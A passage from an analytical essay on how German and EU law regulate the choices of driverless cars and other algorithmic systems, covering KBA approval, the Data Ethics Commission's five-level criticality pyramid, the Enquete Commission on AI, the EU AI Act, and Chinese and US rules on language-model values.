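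Either of the missing rules would have helped. A ban on offsetting might have stopped engineers from adding up risks across different people, and a duty to save the greater number would have favoured A.

### How the authority checks compliance

Before the KBA can approve a vehicle, the manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets section 1e(2). It must also submit a safety concept, a description of the vehicle's functions and a catalogue of test scenarios. The ordinance makes the risk weighing and the Mercedes rule conditions of approval. The KBA may test compliance with any requirement and can demand access to software and algorithms when it monitors vehicles on the market. It must withdraw the approval if the manufacturer's declaration was false, and a legal challenge does not suspend the withdrawal.

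The tests must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven vehicles. This makes the commission's positive balance of risks a standard that engineers must meet. The EU standard is slightly lower, because a risk counts as unreasonable only if it exceeds that of a comparable human-driven vehicle. Both standards concern overall safety, so a car could meet either while distributing the remaining risk unfairly.

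Checking how a car chooses between people is much harder. No one can stage a fatal dilemma on a test track, so examiners would have to use simulations or read the code. The form manufacturers use to describe their driving system for EU approval has headings for sensors, software architecture, safety concept and much else, but none for the rules the system follows in such dilemmas.

Evidence from real accidents would also be incomplete. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle's keeper to store data about accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. The list includes position, speed, acceleration and software version, but it doesn't expressly include the paths the car rejected or the risks it assigned to each person. Investigators could establish that the car swerved towards the cyclists, but not whether it had compared three risks of 1% with one of 2% or had failed to detect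 the cyclists. Requiring cars to store their risk estimates would make the existing rules easier to enforce.

### Driverless vehicles in Germany by late 2026

For several years, German law on automated driving was ahead of its use on the roads. Kizilirmak (2026) explains in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that robotaxis are already legal in principle, but in June 2026 AUTO BILD's *Autonomes Fahren* still contrasted Germany with China and the United States, where self-driving cars are a reality. The magazine had watched the association of German technical inspection bodies demonstrate a kind of driving test for robotaxis in Berlin, using EDGAR, a research car from TUM. The demonstration was meant to show how examiners could assess a vehicle before an authority approves its operating area.

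Freight has moved faster in at least one case. *Lidls fahrerloser Lkw* (Kellerhoff, 2026) describes an electric Level 4 truck that the supermarket chain Lidl is running in Hesse with KBA approval. The truck has no cab, so the Mercedes rule, which bars a vehicle from favoring its occupants over people outside it, has little relevance here. The rule will matter more for passenger services, and Autohaus's *Fragen & Antworten* reports that Tesla wants to build its Cybercab robotaxi near Berlin.

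The Act also requires the transport ministry to evaluate, after the end of 2023, how the new rules have worked in practice and to report to parliament. It lists the development of autonomous driving, data protection and the lessons from test permits as particular subjects. The accident rules are not on that list, though the ministry may include them.

### Planners that distribute risk, and systems that learn

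In 2023 the engineer Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues in Munich published a path-planning algorithm that tries to answer the distribution question directly. It estimates the risk each possible path creates for each road user, then combines five principles: minimise total risk, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for the danger, and never exceed a maximum acceptable risk. In the example above, the first principle favours path A and the second favours path B, so the choice depends on how the programmer weights them. Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo replied in the same year that "we need more precise legal rules, rather than mere ethical guidelines" for such algorithms. The algorithm supports their case because it makes clear which numbers a legislator would have to supply.

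A system that has learned to drive from recorded data may have no such numbers to inspect. The commission anticipated this in rule 18, which allows self-learning systems only as far as they make driving safer, and only if they meet the safety requirements for vehicle control and do not undermine the other rules. The later legal texts fit such systems poorly. The ordinance describes a car that detects objects, predicts their movements, weighs the risks and then selects a manoeuvre, but a single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands may not have these separate steps. Requirement (c) forbids a system to "provide for" a weighting by personal characteristics. If a network has learned from human drivers to leave more room for children than for old people, a manufacturer might argue that the ban doesn't apply because nobody provided for that weighting.

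A court should reject that argument, because accepting it would reward manufacturers for not knowing what their software does. Examiners can also test for such habits without understanding the network. They can run the same simulated scene twice, changing only the pedestrian's apparent age, and compare how the car drives. They would need to interpret slower driving near a child carefully, because it may be justified by the risk that the child runs into the road. The ordinance already requires a manufacturer to get the KBA's permission before using any change made after approval. A car is therefore not allowed to keep changing its own driving behaviour on the road, and examiners can repeat their tests on each new version.

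### Silence and the manufacturers

Kirchmair concludes that the Act leaves manufacturers "a lot of freedom" in dilemmas. He argues that the state has a duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights, so it must settle such questions rather than leave them to private companies. He also thinks that general phrases suitable for human drivers are too vague for software and that lawmakers will have to "put numbers in the law".

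Kriebitz and colleagues defend leaving some questions to courts, ethics codes and companies. They regard the Act as a cautious first step, a "proof of concept" for a few vehicles in limited areas, which parliament can amend later. Meanwhile, courts can draw on the constitution and on data protection and discrimination law, while ethics codes and good company practice cover matters such as transparency, protection against hackers and the design of controls. They considered unavoidable accidents less urgent at that stage because so few vehicles were involved.

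Their defence is convincing for those other matters, where companies know more than parliament and rules would soon be out of date. It doesn't work for the choice between the occupant and the three cyclists, because the commission's code has no agreed answer that a company could adopt. Kriebitz and colleagues largely accept this, writing that the public sector should decide about numbers because companies "lack the moral legitimacy" to do so where ethics gives no clear answer. They agree with Kirchmair on this point. Their case for waiting depends on driverless vehicles remaining rare.

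## The Data Ethics Commission and the Enquete Commission on AI

In the summer of 2018, a year after the ethics commission on automated driving published its twenty rules, the federal government set up the Data Ethics Commission and the Bundestag set up the Enquete Commission on AI. Both were to consider algorithmic systems of every kind. Driverless cars are still rare, but almost everybody deals with software that sets prices, rates borrowers or ranks the news. The two commissions wrote mainly about who may use a system, what those people must disclose and who inspects it, and seldom about what values to build into the system itself.

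### A year of work on data and algorithms

The government set up the Data Ethics Commission on 18 July 2018 and gave it one year to propose ethical guidelines and concrete measures. According to the commission's summary of its opinion, the government asked about algorithmic decisions, AI and data. The members merged the first two subjects because they regarded AI as a type of algorithmic system that raises much the same ethical and legal questions as other types. This was sensible, since a rejected borrower has the same complaint whether a neural network or a hand-written formula produced the rejection.

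Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law, and Christiane Woopen, a professor of medical ethics, led the sixteen-member Data Ethics Commission. Dirk Heckmann and Klaus Müller had also served on the 2017 commission. Dieter Kempf was president of the Federation of German Industries, and Paul Nemitz came from the European Commission's justice department. Marit Hansen, a member and the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, described the work in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020). Lawyers outnumbered members from other disciplines, and few members had thorough training in ethics. Hansen thought this was consistent with the commission's brief.

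The members met for at least two days every month, whereas the 2017 commission met five times in all. Hansen recalls that they quickly agreed on abstract statements but then found how much they still had to settle in the details. Working through concrete scenarios helped. On 23 October 2019 they presented 75 recommendations, adopted by consensus. Hansen (2021), in *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission aus Sicht der Datenschutzaufsicht*, adds that they reworked the text until everyone found it acceptable enough and nobody dissented from any part. Unanimity probably helped the opinion politically, but it makes disagreements harder to see than in the 2017 report, which recorded them.

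### Seven principles and three kinds of decision

The opinion names seven principles without ranking them: human dignity, self-determination, privacy, security, democracy, justice and solidarity, and sustainability. Rule 7 of the 2017 code requires a programmer to prioritize protecting a cyclist over an empty van, but an unranked list provides no comparable instruction. The 2017 commission used dignity to limit what a car may do to people in an accident, while the Data Ethics Commission used it to rule out total digital surveillance and humiliation through deception, manipulation or exclusion.

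A fixed ranking would hardly have worked for such a wide field, because privacy and security can't be ranked the same way for a hospital alarm, a court and a news feed. The commission left much of this balancing to later rules, but it insisted that ethical principles cannot replace regulation and that the elected legislature must make the central decisions where fundamental rights are at stake.

It also distinguished three kinds of decision by how much they leave to a human being:

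- In an algorithm-based decision, a person decides with the help of calculated information.
- In an algorithm-driven decision, a person still decides, but the system's output restricts their real freedom to choose.
- An algorithm-determined decision takes effect automatically, with no human decision in the individual case.

A loan officer who reads an applicant's credit score along with the rest of the file makes an algorithm-based decision. If her bank allows her two minutes per case and makes her justify every departure from the score, the decision is algorithm-driven. If the bank's website refuses the loan automatically, the decision is algorithm-determined.

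The distinction matters because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "confirm". The commission also wanted safeguards for the other two kinds of decision, since a score can affect people almost as much when a human formally decides. It wanted to replace the prohibition in Article 22 with graded rules, which could make some fully automated decisions easier. A driverless car's emergency manoeuvres are algorithm-determined, because no human could decide in time.

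### The criticality pyramid

Under the commission's scheme, a system's criticality (its potential for harm) determines how strictly the state regulates it. Assessors consider how likely harm is and how severe it could be. Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how many people the system affects, and how badly it could harm individuals and society. Likelihood depends partly on the algorithm's role in the decision and on whether anyone can reverse the effects. Both may also depend on whether the state or a company runs the system, and on how much market power the company has.

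The scheme has five levels. The examples below come from Hansen's slides and from *Germany’s data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decisions.

| Level | Potential for harm | Example | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Drinks machine, spam filter | No special measures |
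| 2 | Some | Dynamic pricing in online shops | Labelling, a published risk assessment, later checks |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Personalised pricing | In addition, approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | Credit scoring by a near-monopoly | In addition, disclosure of factors and weights, live access for regulators |
| 5 | Untenable | Autonomous weapons | Partial or complete ban |

Not understanding how software works need not be a problem. Hansen points out that few people understand their spam filter, but it moves suspicious messages to a folder where they can look for mistakes. A person with a bad score from a dominant credit agency has no such remedy, and may find that every bank in the country relies on the same score. At Level 4, the agency might have to publish the factors it uses and their weights, and give regulators a permanent connection to the running system. The same formula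 used by a small lender could belong on a lower level, because the pyramid classifies how and where software is used rather than the code itself.

Under the Data Ethics Commission's approach, a system's criticality rises with the number of people it affects, whereas the 2017 commission could not agree on whether a car may count the people in its path. Nobody dies because of the Data Ethics Commission's count, which only determines how closely the state supervises a system.

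Hansen writes that systems able to cause injury or death have a much higher criticality than a spam filter. A driverless car would therefore presumably belong on Level 3 or 4, and the KBA's approval procedure is the kind of control the commission envisaged for Level 3. The pyramid would call for a thorough inspection of the car's software, but it doesn't help the authorities decide how the software should choose between the car's occupant and the three cyclists.

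### The exceptions

A few recommendations do prescribe what a system should produce. The commission wanted the few platforms that act as gatekeepers to public debate to offer users, at least as an option, a balanced selection of posts that reflects a plurality of opinion. This specifies a value, although the commission did not say how an engineer should measure balance. For insurance that sets premiums by monitoring customers, it demanded a clear causal link between the data and the risk, and a cap on how far personalised prices may differ from ordinary ones, but it left others to set the percentage.

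The commission also opposed perfect automatic enforcement of the law. It said that no one has a general right to break rules, but it wanted a human to be able to override a technical barrier in a particular case. German vehicle law later gave the technical supervisor of a driverless car a similar power.

The recommendations for public bodies mostly concern officials and procedures. The commission considered state use particularly sensitive and called for at least a comprehensive risk assessment. It recommended confining algorithms to peripheral tasks in courts and lawmaking, but it saw great potential in administration and wanted parliament to allow more automated procedures there. An authority must still give reasons for each decision. This requirement may prevent it from using a system too complex to explain, but does not specify what the system should prioritize.

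### Objections to the pyramid

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported some of the commission's recommendations on data but rejected its view of algorithms. Bitkom's *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten und den Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020) complains that Germany will not create trust in digital technology by assigning a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine. Bitkom agreed that risk depends on where and how people use an algorithm, but thought the commission had stated this principle and then failed to follow it, which would lead to overregulation.

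The drinks machine is a poor example. The commission put such systems on Level 1 because their potential for harm is zero or negligible, and it wanted no requirements for them beyond those that apply to any product. Wendehorst says in a later presentation, *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, that most algorithmic systems need no regulation at all. Bitkom has a better case against Level 2, where any system with "some potential for harm" would need a published risk assessment, because that phrase could cover a lot of ordinary business software.

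AlgorithmWatch welcomed several of the proposals but found parts of them "blurry". *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold* (Meyer, 2019) quotes its comment that thousands of systems already exist and that several might fall between categories. Academics raised related doubts in Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*. An information systems scholar in Münster asked who would set the levels and whether that process would be democratically legitimate. A professor of media and algorithms in Paderborn doubted that five simple levels could capture so much complexity, and observed that the commission itself had added separate requirements for courts and media platforms.

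The commission said the legislature should develop a uniform assessment scheme from the commission's criteria, and called the five levels only a useful first stage. That settles who should decide, but not how to classify hard cases. Dynamic pricing is on Level 2 and personalised pricing on Level 3, so a shop whose prices respond partly to demand and partly to the customer's browsing history could argue for either level. Regulating people instead of machines still requires defining terms. The difficult ones in the pyramid are "some", "significant" and "serious", as "personal characteristics" and "reduce harm" were in the vehicle rules.

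### The Enquete Commission's 800 pages

The Bundestag's Enquete Commission on artificial intelligence brought together 38 members of parliament and outside experts. Its report of 28 October 2020 appeared as Bundestag paper 19/23700 after two years of work. The report runs to more than 800 pages, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (Röspel, 2020), a statement by the Social Democrats' spokesman on the commission.

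Its general position on values was vague. Hoffmann (2020) reports in *Nicht besonders clever* that the commission concluded that AI brings a change in values and is "not bad per se", but needs to be shaped democratically. This shaping should be based on an agreement about what a good and just life means for people now and in future generations. Developers could not derive instructions from that position because the agreement did not yet exist.

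The Social Democrats wanted an inspection body for algorithms, an "algorithm TÜV" named after the organisations that inspect German cars, to guard against discrimination when software assesses borrowers or job applicants. The Enquete Commission could not agree on one. A year earlier, the Data Ethics Commission's members, who did not have to vote along party lines, had unanimously recommended a more modest institution, a national centre of competence to support the authorities that already supervise each sector.

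Hoffmann concludes that none of the project groups developed concrete measures, which is a little harsh on the economy group. The Enquete Commission's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019) mentions "sandboxes" in which companies could quickly try out ideas, and data spaces for developing AI. But these measures promote AI and don't specify what an AI system should respect.

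On values, members disagreed about why Germany should promote AI. A minority of the economy group held that AI deserves support only if it serves the common good. The Left was the only parliamentary group to abstain on the final report. Petra Sitte, one of its members on the Enquete Commission, said it abstained because the report contained no proposals for basing AI development on a different European concept of social and democratic values. She said the report defined Germany's own development merely through competition with the United States and China. Her complaint has some force, because the commission called for an agreement on the good life without proposing one. But a bank could not work out from her view how its software should treat a particular borrower.

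The Enquete Commission also depended on a government that had not commissioned its advice. Halfway through its work, Green members of parliament wrote that such a body has an effect only if the government takes up and examines its recommendations. Their question is printed with the federal government's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*. The 2017 commission had an advantage because the minister who appointed it wanted its rules.

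### What reached the EU AI Act

The Data Ethics Commission asked for an EU regulation on algorithmic systems, with general rules based on criticality and more detailed laws for each sector. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency for others and leaves most of the rest alone. The Act clearly resembles the commission's proposal, but the evidence that the proposal influenced it is weaker.

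The European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 mentioned the German proposal for five levels, from no regulation to a complete ban, so officials in Brussels knew of the pyramid when they began work on the Act. Nemitz, who had helped write the opinion, also worked for the European Commission, though this alone doesn't show that he brought the idea into the draft. European law on medical devices, which had long sorted products into classes by risk, was among the other models available.

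Wendehorst thought the European Commission's draft of April 2021 reflected many points in the German opinion, including the risk-based structure, the broad definition of AI and the role of sectoral authorities. But she warned that the similar-looking risk pyramids should not hide important differences. The draft let most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, and it gave the people affected no right to an explanation. She also asked why the ban on social scoring covered only public authorities, and why the bans on manipulation required physical or psychological harm.

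The final Act addresses several of these criticisms. Its ban on social scoring covers companies, the broader term "significant harm" replaces the earlier wording on manipulation, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Many others had made similar demands, so these changes should not be credited to the Data Ethics Commission. Self-assessment remains the rule for most uses on the Act's high-risk list. The Act also differs from the pyramid on two of the pyramid's own examples. Personalised pricing in ordinary shops is not on the high-risk list, and autonomous weapons fall outside the Act because it excludes military systems.

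The AI Act also largely excludes driverless cars. It leaves them to type-approval law and requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when making new rules under that law. Those requirements cover matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The AI Act does not set an order of priorities for machines in general like the one the 2022 vehicle regulation sets for cars.

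The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans have applied since February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as credit scoring. Germany was late with its implementing law. Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025, but the Bundestag's digital committee did not hold its hearing on the government's bill until 23 March 2026. AlgorithmWatch submitted Sombetzki's *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026) for that hearing. The bill makes the Federal Network Agency the main supervisor and gives it a competence centre to support other authorities, much as the Data Ethics Commission had suggested. Klaus Müller of the Data Ethics Commission became the agency's president in 2022.

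### Values for language models in China and the United States

Other governments have since prescribed values for language models directly. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that incites people to subvert the state. They also require providers to prevent discrimination by age, sex, health and other characteristics, a list that overlaps with the German one for cars. Services that can sway public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must register the algorithms. A technical standard of February 2024 adds numerical thresholds to the broad wording. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. German vehicle law states fairly precisely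 what a car may not consider, but sets no comparable test.

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Like the German ban on personal characteristics, this rule works by exclusion, but it is much harder to apply because people disagree far more about what counts as partisan than about what counts as age. The order's own example of dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", is not a neutral choice. Agencies enforce the order through their contracts, and a vendor can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing the instructions and specifications behind its model. A vendor that loses a contract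 may still sell the same model to other customers, whereas a driverless car without approval may not operate on any public road in Germany.
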